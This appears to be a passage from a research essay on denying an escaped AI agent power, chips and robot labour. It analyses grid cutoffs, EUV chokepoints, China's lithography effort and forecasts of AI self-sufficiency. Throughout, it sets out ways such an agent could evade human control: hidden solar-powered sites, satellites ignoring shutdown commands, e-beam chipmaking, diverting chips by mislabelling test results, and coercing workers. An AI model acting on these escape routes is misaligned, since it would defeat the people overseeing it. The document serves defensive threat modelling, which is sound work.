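Texas has gone further with Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. It requires users of at least 75 megawatts that connect after 2025 to have equipment that allows them to be cut off during a grid emergency. The law also allows the grid operator, ERCOT, to tell some large users to switch to backup generators or reduce demand before a shortage becomes severe.

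This is useful for resource denial because the equipment would already be in place. But the law is meant to keep the grid running, and it gives nobody the power to disconnect a customer for running an untrusted agent. Defenders would need another law or an emergency order. The 75-megawatt threshold is also high. That much power would run more than 53,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, and the 14-megawatt building would fall well below it.

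Defenders also have to know which building to disconnect. If they knew only the neighbourhood, they would have to cut off everyone there, and an agent with copies in several cities would survive. Disconnecting a large commercial data centre would also shut down its other customers' systems, which could include hospital records or the defenders' own AI.

States can also cut power by force. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes Iranian drone strikes on 1 March 2026 that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East and interrupted their power. Fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Force works against a site whose owner refuses to cooperate, but it risks war if the site is in another country.

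### When the site makes its own power

Data centres have backup power so that they can keep running when the grid fails. Batteries take over within moments and diesel generators follow, often with enough fuel on site for a day or more. Disconnecting a data centre from the grid therefore won't stop it until the fuel runs out, unless someone inside also shuts down the generators.

How long the site then lasts depends on its size. A 14-megawatt site would burn roughly 90,000 litres of diesel a day, or three tanker lorries' worth, and defenders could see and stop the lorries. A 56-kilowatt site would burn about 360 litres a day, which someone could deliver by van.

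Gas turbines can run indefinitely on piped gas, so the gas supplier, rather than the electricity company, can cut a site's power by closing a valve. Turbines are also hard to hide and can make a site more visible. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, photographed 35 turbines at xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. Thermal images showed that most of them were running.

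Generating power on site can make a data centre less visible to anyone who relies on utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make off-grid sites seem normal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a state could use a nuclear reactor like those on aircraft carriers, some of which generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. An agent on its own would find a reactor very hard to obtain.

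Solar panels and batteries are a greater problem at small scale because there is no fuel supply to stop. Supplying 56 kilowatts around the clock in a reasonably sunny place would take about 1,400 square metres of panels, roughly the roof of a supermarket, and about 900 kilowatt-hours of batteries to last 16 hours without sun. Both are ordinary commercial purchases. Defenders would have to find the site and go there to turn it off. Supplying 14 megawatts this way would take 35 hectares of panels, which would be easy to see in satellite images.

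### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in space would have its own solar power and no grid connection. The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025, and Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital computing. That figure is more an ambition than a construction schedule, but SpaceX can launch satellites on its own rockets.

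An orbital site would be much harder to hide than a basement. Supplying the 56 kilowatts that one copy needs would take about 140 square metres of solar panels, and governments and private companies already track far smaller objects. They also detect rocket launches, which only a few countries and companies can carry out. Defenders could therefore inspect the chips before launch, register them and refuse to launch replacements.

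A satellite's operator can command it to shut down, and defenders can close the ground stations that link it to the internet. But an agent that controlled the satellite's software might ignore the command, and it could use laser links to send messages through other satellites with working ground stations. Defenders would then have to cut off the whole network or destroy the satellite, and destroying it would scatter debris among their own satellites. Any shutdown device that the agent can't override would therefore have to be installed before launch.

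## The industrial record: how hard advanced chips are to make

An agent that pays for its electricity and keeps its sites small still needs chips, which it can't copy the way it copies its own software in minutes. If defenders control the few fabs that make advanced chips, even an agent with plenty of money and electricity can only take a larger share of the chips that already exist. Fabrication therefore looks like the chokepoint that would still hold after the others had failed. China has spent years trying to get around it with state money and engineers hired from abroad, which provides evidence about how hard that is.

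### How a chip is made

Chips start as a blank disc of silicon called a wafer. The fab coats the wafer with a thin film of material and then with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a pattern onto the photoresist. The fab then bakes and develops the wafer, etches away the unprotected material, and sometimes fires charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties. This produces one layer, and the fab repeats the cycle for each additional layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography.

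Lithography sets a limit on how small a chip's features can be. The smallest feature a machine can print is

*CD* = *k*₁ × *λ* / *NA*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and *k*₁ depends on the rest of the process. Most layers of most chips come from deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these, called immersion machines, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, usually with an *NA* of 0.33. For the same *k*₁, they can print features about 3.5 times smaller.

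A fab without EUV can still print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which engineers call multipatterning. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment. TrendForce (2025) reports estimates that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would pay up to 50% more than TSMC for a wafer at the 5 nm generation, and that as few as 33% of the chips would work. (Names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels for generations of chips, and a smaller number means a more advanced one.)

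### A machine that only one company sells

An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Mirrors that take months to produce then focus the light from the plasma. The most advanced machines weigh 180 tons, and a typical one costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Only ASML makes EUV machines. Each contains more than 100,000 components, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026). ASML has 5,100 suppliers across all its products, and some are as hard to replace as ASML itself. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the EUV optics works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it.

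Even ASML can't expand quickly. It planned to build at least 60 EUV machines in 2026, 36% more than it sold in 2025 (Jacobs, 2026, *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*). Its target for 2027 is about 85 (Jacob, 2026, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*). It had planned capacity for 110 in 2028 and is now considering perhaps a dozen more (Khaleej Times, 2026, *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*). Its 2028 capacity would then be about 2.5 to 2.8 times its 2025 output. ASML already has the designs, the trained staff and more orders than it can fill, yet the first phase of its new Dutch campus won't open until 2029. A newcomer would also have to build up most of the suppliers.

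The number of machines doesn't strictly limit compute, though. The world's AI compute has been growing much faster than ASML's output, partly because chip designs have improved and chipmakers have given AI a larger share of their production. An agent that gained influence over existing fabs could get many more chips without any new machines.

### China's attempt to copy the machine

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had finished building a prototype early that year. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by the time of the report.

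The project relied heavily on former ASML engineers, who worked on the Shenzhen team under false names. China had begun a drive in 2019 to recruit chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The project took parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters it would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. They also said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the team can't get optics as good as Zeiss's.

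The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Commercial production would still be a long way off at either date. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines in 2019.

Public evidence on the light sources also suggests a large gap. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the start-up Langdao Silex has demonstrated a 15-watt source. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests that China may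 publicise prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. That may well explain announcements by start-ups, but it fits the Shenzhen project poorly, because the government tried hard to hide it.

China has made more progress with immersion DUV. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has started producing immersion machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but the machines still need more testing. ASML sold 45 immersion machines in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Many critical parts of the Chinese machines come from Japan, so production can still depend on a foreign government's permission.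 Late deliveries have limited output in 2026.

Other chipmaking equipment has been much easier to replace. Chinese suppliers provided over 40% of the etching and thin-film equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, and most of that was for older chips or packaging. The same government backed all of these efforts, which suggests that lithography is unusually hard and that weak industrial policy doesn't fully explain China's slow progress.

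### A forecast based on one precedent

The AI Futures Project expects Chinese EUV machines to reach large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s. Its forecast is for large-scale production of chips at 5 nm or better, which is much harder than making a few working chips in a laboratory. The forecast can therefore be right even if the Shenzhen project meets its 2028 goal.

Its forecasters used two methods, both based on ASML's history. One measures how long the whole industry took to get from commercial EUV development to 5 nm chips. An American consortium began that development in 1997, and TSMC started making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 23 years later. If China's effort began in 2015, when an official industrial plan made EUV a goal, and takes as long, it will reach the same point in 2038. If serious work began in 2021, when Huawei took a central role, the date is 2044.

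The other method compares China's 2025 prototype with ASML's early demonstration machines, shipped between 2006 and 2008, which the forecasters judged to be roughly equivalent. ASML's technology took another 12 to 14 years to reach commercial 5 nm production. At the same pace, China would get there between 2037 and 2039. The two methods give earlier dates, between 2032 and 2038, for immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips at scale.

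The estimate depends heavily on which ASML machine the Shenzhen prototype most resembles. If it is closer to ASML's first prototype, from 2001, the same 18-year wait for the first commercial chips would end in 2043. ASML is also the only company that has succeeded with EUV, so nobody can say whether its pace was fast or slow for such a project.

China could beat these dates because it knows which approach worked. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before switching to tin, and China can skip that step. It can also steal trade secrets, hire more of ASML's staff and spend without waiting for a commercial return. It might succeed with a different light source, such as the particle accelerator that researchers at Tsinghua University are working on, although the AI Futures Project is very sceptical of such alternatives.

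But China may take longer than ASML did. ASML improved its machines by working closely with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which ran real wafers through them. Chinese fabs have generally avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's are better. China's suppliers also have less experience than Zeiss had when it started on EUV, and a serious delay in one component would hold up the whole machine.

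Analysts at the bank UBS also think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They expect high-volume production of immersion DUV machines sooner, between 2028 and 2031. The AI Futures Project's later dates are consistent with this, because a fab needs time to get good 7 nm chips out of a new machine.

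### Whether superhuman engineers would be faster

China's engineers are human. A superintelligent agent might design a machine in days that took them years, but it would still have to build and test it. The effect of a faster designer depends on how much of the time goes into each kind of work. Suppose a project would take people *T* years, and a share *p* of that time goes into thinking, coding and analysis, which AI could do *k* times as fast. The project would then take

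*T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*) years.

Take the 12 years that ASML's technology needed to get from its 2008 demonstration machines to commercial production, and suppose that thinking took up half of it. An AI that thinks ten times as fast would cut the total to 6.6 years. Infinitely fast thinking would only cut it to six. To do much better, the AI would have to need fewer physical tests. If it needed half as many and also thought ten times as fast, the project would take 3.6 years. (The half is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured it.)

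There is good reason to think the physical share is large. Each EUV machine takes months to assemble, and one missing component can stop final assembly, as Jacobs reports. A change early in the process may cause a defect hundreds of steps later, so engineers have to wait weeks or months to see its full effect. Some defects appear only when a fab is running at full volume. An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab guesses that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chipmaking capacity from 14% a year to only 17% or 18%. He expects humanoid robots to add very little. But his estimate covers only the next two or three years and assumes that the AI would improve existing methods, not replace them.

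Unwritten know-how is another obstacle. According to the AI Futures Project, seven industry experts surveyed in 2021 rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as three others combined: investment, blueprints and access to machines to inspect. Even ASML loses such knowledge. Its PAS 5500 machines date from the early 1990s, and most of the engineers who understood them are presumably near retirement or gone. To keep the machines running until at least 2035, ASML has had to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer some of its own parts.

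Experienced people can also transfer know-how quickly. Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, raised the share of SMIC's 14 nm chips that worked from 3% to 95% in less than a year. If one manager and the engineers he brought with him can do that, an AI that had learned as much might do the same in many fabs at once. The industry is producing plenty of the data an AI would need to learn this know-how from engineers instead of rediscovering it. The cameras above the desks in Shenzhen record the kind of skilled handwork that manuals leave out. ASML has invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral and plans to explore using its models in ASML's products, research and operations.

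A more radical reply is that an agent could avoid EUV altogether. The existing supply chain developed to make chips cheaply, and an agent that cared little about cost could choose slower, simpler tools. The usual example is electron-beam lithography, which draws a pattern directly onto the wafer with a fine beam, without a mask. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that drawing point by point is far slower than projecting a whole pattern at once, so the method is confined to niche uses such as research and making masks.

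A single electron beam would take roughly 20 days to write one layer on a 300 mm wafer. This assumes that the beam carries 10 nanoamperes, the photoresist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, and the pattern covers a quarter of the wafer. An EUV machine prints 220 wafers an hour, so matching it would take roughly 100,000 beams, and no company would build a factory like that.

But an escaped agent could get by with far fewer chips than TSMC makes. If a chip has 20 layers that need the finest patterns, 100 beams could draw those layers on about 90 wafers a year. At 60 large chips per wafer, a third of them working, that would yield 1,800 working chips a year, enough to run 45 copies of the agent at 40 chips each. The agent would also need the rest of a fab, fast memory chips and a way to keep the beams precisely aligned for weeks. Smuggled chips would probably be cheaper and easier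 to get for a long time. Still, the calculation suggests that the EUV monopoly protects much better against an agent that wants to match the industry than against one that wants a few thousand chips.

A more speculative route is to grow a computer from ordinary biological materials. Brains show that a powerful one is physically possible, but nobody knows how to make a useful one. A superintelligent agent might find out how, so defenders can't safely assume that controlling silicon means controlling all computing.

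### Chips and machines already in use

An agent that already had chips could keep using them for years. An agent with 4,000 chips would lose 18 a year at the 0.45% yearly replacement rate of the US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier. Even if 10% failed each year, half would still be working after six and a half years. The agent could probably make its chips last longer by running them cooler and taking parts from broken servers. If its software kept improving, it could become more capable while its hardware slowly wore out.

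Stopping production for everyone could backfire, because a relative cap lasts longer when the defenders' compute keeps growing. So defenders gain more from a chokepoint that keeps supplying them but not the agent, although smuggling and rented compute then become problems again.

Older fabs are also good enough to make useful AI chips. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018 using immersion DUV machines, and Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was made with that process. The later version of the A100 has about a third of an H100's peak computing speed but the same 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 40 of them could still hold one copy of a frontier model, although it would run more slowly. An EUV chokepoint makes such chips less competitive as the frontier advances, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making them.

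The machines that make these older chips last a long time. ASML reports that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. According to the AI Futures Project, China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and an export ban would not remove them.

Suppliers could still refuse to service the machines they have sold. The Match Act, as introduced in April 2026, would ban servicing the immersion machines already installed at five major Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have prepared for this by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. Nobody seems to know how long a modern fab could operate without its suppliers. A service ban would be a useful test of how quickly a sophisticated machine fails without its maker's support.

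### Who runs the fab

A fab is a good place to enforce resource denial only if defenders can trust whoever runs it, which increasingly includes software. According to the Samsung engineer, leading fabs already process wafers automatically, and people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. ASML's software measures the printed patterns, calculates a correction for each exposure and sends it back to the lithography machine. Its models of the printing process increasingly use machine learning. These tools are narrow, and nothing suggests that they have goals of their own, but a more capable agent in their place could influence what a fab makes.

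Such an agent could steal chips without running a secret production line. Suppose a fab makes a million working AI chips a year and the agent controls the software that tests them. It could label one good chip in a thousand as defective and divert 1,000 chips a year, enough for 25 copies of itself. Normal variation in the number of faulty chips would easily hide the loss. An accomplice would still have to take the chips out of the scrap and have them packaged. Defenders could make this much harder by retesting a sample of rejected chips on equipment the agent can't reach and destroying the rest in front of witnesses.

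People also have some leverage because they do the repairs. If technicians refused to work, a fab would gradually stop, whatever its software did. An agent in charge of a fab would have to keep the staff cooperative or ignorant until robots could replace them. The Samsung engineer thinks fab owners would test such robots for months before trusting them, because fitting the wrong seal on one machine could cause enormous losses. An agent that had already taken control might accept that risk.

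## Forecasts: when AI systems could build and maintain their own machines

An AI agent depends on fab technicians, and also on people who mine copper, mend power lines and replace failed servers. Any of them could refuse to work for an agent they opposed. Without them, its hardware would gradually fail, however many chips it had. Robots that could do the same jobs would remove this leverage. They could also build power plants and chip factories for the agent, so defenders would gain much less by refusing to sell it either.

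*Self-sufficient AI* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, describes the point at which people would lose this leverage completely. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain its chips and power supply, and eventually to mine quartz, make new chips and put up buildings to hold them.

The definition depends on both what AI can do and what people have handed over to it. As Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, AI systems might be capable of running every power plant and still not meet it because people had kept that work for themselves. An agent that killed everyone before reaching self-sufficiency would also destroy itself. But Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over while they still needed people, by manipulating or coercing them. In that case, workers might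 not be free to protect themselves by refusing to work.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They compared their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk.

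Lee doubts that robots' hands are close to good enough. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by poor control than by poor bodies, in which case better software would make existing robots much more useful. The history of remote control provides some support for this. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out that people have used remote manipulators on radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple split-hook prostheses. Binder concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a competent controller can do a lot with crude hands.

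This doesn't answer Lee's point about repairs, which is that a human body can work for decades, while a robot prototype may need fixing after a few days. His example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. When he saw them working well on a university campus six years ago, he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, though he suspects maintenance costs and thin profits.

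An agent that wanted independence might not care about profit, but its robots would still have to do at least as much work as it takes to keep them running.

Lee also expects the last few per cent of physical work to be very hard to automate because it is spread all over the world. Somebody has to crawl under a building to connect a fibre-optic cable, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. He thinks companies will mostly combine cheap specialised machines with people who do whatever the machines can't. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to become able to do many of these jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

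Lee and Cotra disagree most about how quickly AI can learn. Lee imagines every semiconductor worker disappearing but the machines and textbooks remaining, and thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

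Lee's argument rests on how slowly working robots have spread in the past, and Cotra's rests on AI systems that don't exist yet, so neither can be tested directly today. They agree on many of the signs to watch for. Lee would move his forecast earlier if cheap, reliable humanoid robots spread rapidly, even with bad hands, since people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs.

### How many people an agent would need

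Defenders could lose most of their leverage well before AI became self-sufficient. Cotra suggests forecasting a weaker milestone, in which an AI population relies on a limited number of unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he estimates that it would take tens of millions of people, not the thousand Cotra had proposed. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people.

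The number of workers required matters because an agent doesn't need everyone to cooperate. If one person in a thousand would work for it, whether for money, under threat or unknowingly, it would have about 8 million workers worldwide. That is too few if it needs 30 million, but far more than enough if it needs 10,000, provided they live in the right places.

AI direction could reduce the number of workers needed. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, estimates that AI could roughly double manual workers' output by coaching them in real time, then triple it again by running firms better. Together, these gains would reduce the 30 million workers to 5 million. The reduction would be much smaller for jobs that need one person in each of many places.

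In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a way to measure how much a strike by human workers would hurt production. She calls AI "adequate" in an industry once removing all the people no longer stops production entirely. At "parity", removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and at "supremacy", production would rise if the people left. A general strike would stop an agent only before adequacy. Between adequacy and parity, it could still cripple the agent's industry, which might be enough if defenders used the time to attack its power supply.

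### How many robots there are

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. They don't consider that trend reliable, because it started from very small numbers and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

Growth has continued in 2026, though estimates vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100, 22,000 and over 30,000 shipments for the first half of the year. The middle figure comes from Counterpoint Research, which counts more than 38,000 for the first nine months, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The state-run Global Times reports in *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* that China's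 authorities expect the country to make more than 100,000 this year. That forecast is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's count unless it includes simpler machines.

Very few of these robots do work that an agent would need, such as repairing power stations. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses are still running trials. The number of robots in industrial jobs is therefore a much better measure of people's remaining leverage than total shipments.

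Humanoid robot production can't expand indefinitely without more precision gear units, called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers and about 2 million of another type each year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four of the other type, so the supply of either would limit production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no reducers went to other uses. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

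Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to cause a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They judge that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Manufacturers would spend much of the first year building factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and over two years in most Western countries. By comparison, the market research firm IDC forecasts shipments of 750,000 in 2030, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026).

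The study assumes ordinary human managers, engineers and workers run the expansion, and excludes robots that build other robots. Both assumptions probably make its figures too low for a world with very capable AI. They also mean people could still stop the expansion. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories.

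Lee's tens of millions of workers might not require tens of millions of robots, because robots don't sleep. Working 8,000 hours a year, 7.5 million robots could replace 30 million people working 2,000 hours. At 3 million robots a year, building them would take two and a half years. This assumes that each robot is as good as a person, rarely breaks, and always has work nearby. A robot kept at a remote mine for occasional repairs would be idle most of the time, just as a person would.

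### When robots build robots

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the feedback loop that Denain and Rivière leave out, and divides it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold once many office workers have moved into manual jobs. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the second, robots take over the remaining physical work, including making robots, and growth no longer depends on the number of people. In the third, very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

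Forethought tentatively estimates that the robot population would at first double in about a year, although its appendix also gives "a few years". One of its methods is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one to two years because robots would also have to build new factories, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

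Forethought expects later doublings to be faster. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, it estimates that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If the first doubling takes a year and the rate doubles after every three doublings, nine doublings take just over five years and multiply the number of robots by 512. Forethought bases its upper limit on speed on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it thinks machines might eventually double in days or weeks. These animals show that such speeds are physically possible, but they don't have to make computer chips, as a self-sustaining robot population would.

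### Binder's estimate

Binder reached a similar starting speed using government statistics. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses input-output tables, which record what each US industry buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

A made-up economy that produces only steel and machines shows how the method works. To turn out one machine a year, it needs 0.8 of a machine in its machine factory and 0.45 in the steelworks that supplies it. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. If the economy puts everything it makes into growth, then

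growth rate = 1 / (0.8 + 0.45) − 0.1 = 0.7 a year,

and the stock of machines doubles in ln 2 / 0.7, or about one year. If the economy reinvests only half of its surplus, the doubling time rises to two years. And if every machine contains a bearing that only the defenders make, the economy grows only as fast as they supply bearings.

Binder does this for 398 industries and finds the mix that grows fastest. The table converts his growth rates to doubling times. Each row adds another cost to those above it.

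| Costs included | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night, with normal stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

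In the round-the-clock case, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time only from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Reinvestment has a larger effect, as the last row shows.

Binder assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017, which probably makes his estimate too slow. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the economy could double in four to eight months if factories adapted to cheap labour. But his doubling times apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery would be 17% of output in that mix, compared with about 1% of US output today. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. An agent could hardly hide an industrial expansion on that scale, so defenders would have several years to respond if they were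 willing to.

These forecasts depend on full automation. The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that machines able to replicate themselves would sharply raise growth, even if AI did no research. Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), are more sceptical about AI's effects because tasks that improve slowly, which they call "weak links", hold back everything that depends on them. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum fairly objected that the series shows an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is.

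Binder answers the worry about weak links by pointing out that automation frees people to do the remaining tasks. If machines can do 19 tasks out of 20, everyone can move to the twentieth, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. This is a good argument about an economy that people want to grow, but it fails for an agent they are trying to stop, because they can refuse to do the twentieth task.

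Averages across industries can also hide a chokepoint. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to yearly doubling, though he doubted it would prevent fairly fast growth. Binder's model treats the United States as a closed economy, but American fabs buy their EUV machines from ASML in the Netherlands. An agent cut off from ASML would have to reproduce that technology before its chip supply could double along with its steel supply.

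### What yearly doubling would do to a cap

A relative cap would fail sooner if an agent could build its own hardware. In the earlier example, defenders hold the agent to 1% of their effective compute and it needs 10% to win. If its hardware doubles every year and the defenders' doesn't grow, the cap fails after 3.3 years even if the agent's software doesn't improve. If the agent also gets a sixfold yearly software gain that the defenders don't, the cap fails after about 11 months, compared with 1.3 years if only its software improves.

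But yearly doubling is slower than the 2.6-fold yearly growth in the world's AI compute. While that growth continued, an agent that made its own chips at Binder's pace would fall further behind in hardware. The growth probably can't last many years without automation, because chipmakers can't keep giving AI a larger share of their production. Once it slowed, defenders would need their own automated industry to keep up, and would have to trust the AI that ran it.

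### Whether raw materials could run short

Mining makes up only about 1% of US output, so even large increases in its cost barely slow Binder's economy. Copper is one of the metals most likely to become expensive. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about as much copper as has been mined so far, and the ore grade would fall to about 0.37%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. For most wiring, manufacturers could instead use aluminium, which is in practically unlimited supply.

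Binder expects only oil to run truly short, after the economy has grown about fourfold. Switching to solar power and batteries would slow growth to a doubling about every year and a half. A much larger solar industry could run into other limits. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that one fast-growing design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, although other designs might avoid caesium.

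Defenders therefore can't count on scarcity to stop an automated economy. They might control a few materials that come from only a handful of places. Heat-resistant magnets for motors contain dysprosium, which comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar, and the common substitute, ferrite, makes far weaker magnets. But an agent running a small number of robots would need very little dysprosium. If each humanoid has 3 kilograms of these magnets and dysprosium is 3% of their weight, 10,000 robots need about 900 kilograms of it, which would fit in a van. The agent could also take magnets from scrapped cars.

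### Who controls the robots and their parts

An agent may not have to build any robots, because businesses will buy them for their own purposes. Each purchase slightly reduces the number of people whose refusal to work would hinder an agent, though no single purchase looks like a security decision. If hotels, warehouses and power companies all have capable robots, an agent that gained control of the robots' software would have a workforce. Defenders would then depend less on whether people would strike and more on who could update the robots, switch them off and supply their spare parts.

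Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). According to Yeniçağ, IDC found that Chinese customers bought 78% of them. The United States and its allies could restrict what their own companies buy, but they have far less control over the supply of robots than over the supply of EUV machines, so worldwide controls would need China's participation.

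Reducers are a weak chokepoint, even though they are the most obvious part to control, because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 in a surge. Cutting off spare parts may work better than blocking new robots, at least while robots wear out as quickly as Lee says. If an agent's robots lasted two years on average without spares, half would fail within about 17 months, far sooner than half of its chips would.

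Defenders could also leave some essential jobs to people, such as reconnecting power lines or replacing certain parts in a fab. This would cost little if Lee is right that companies will need people for the last 1% anyway. But Cotra expects companies to automate those jobs as soon as they can, which would make keeping people in them more expensive every year.

### Biology, molecular machines and factories in space

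Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. A superintelligent agent in a data centre could direct laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Defenders would have no reducers to withhold or construction sites to photograph. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists concealment among several reasons an agent might need molecular machines, because people would see a conventional robot industry and could attack it before it was finished.

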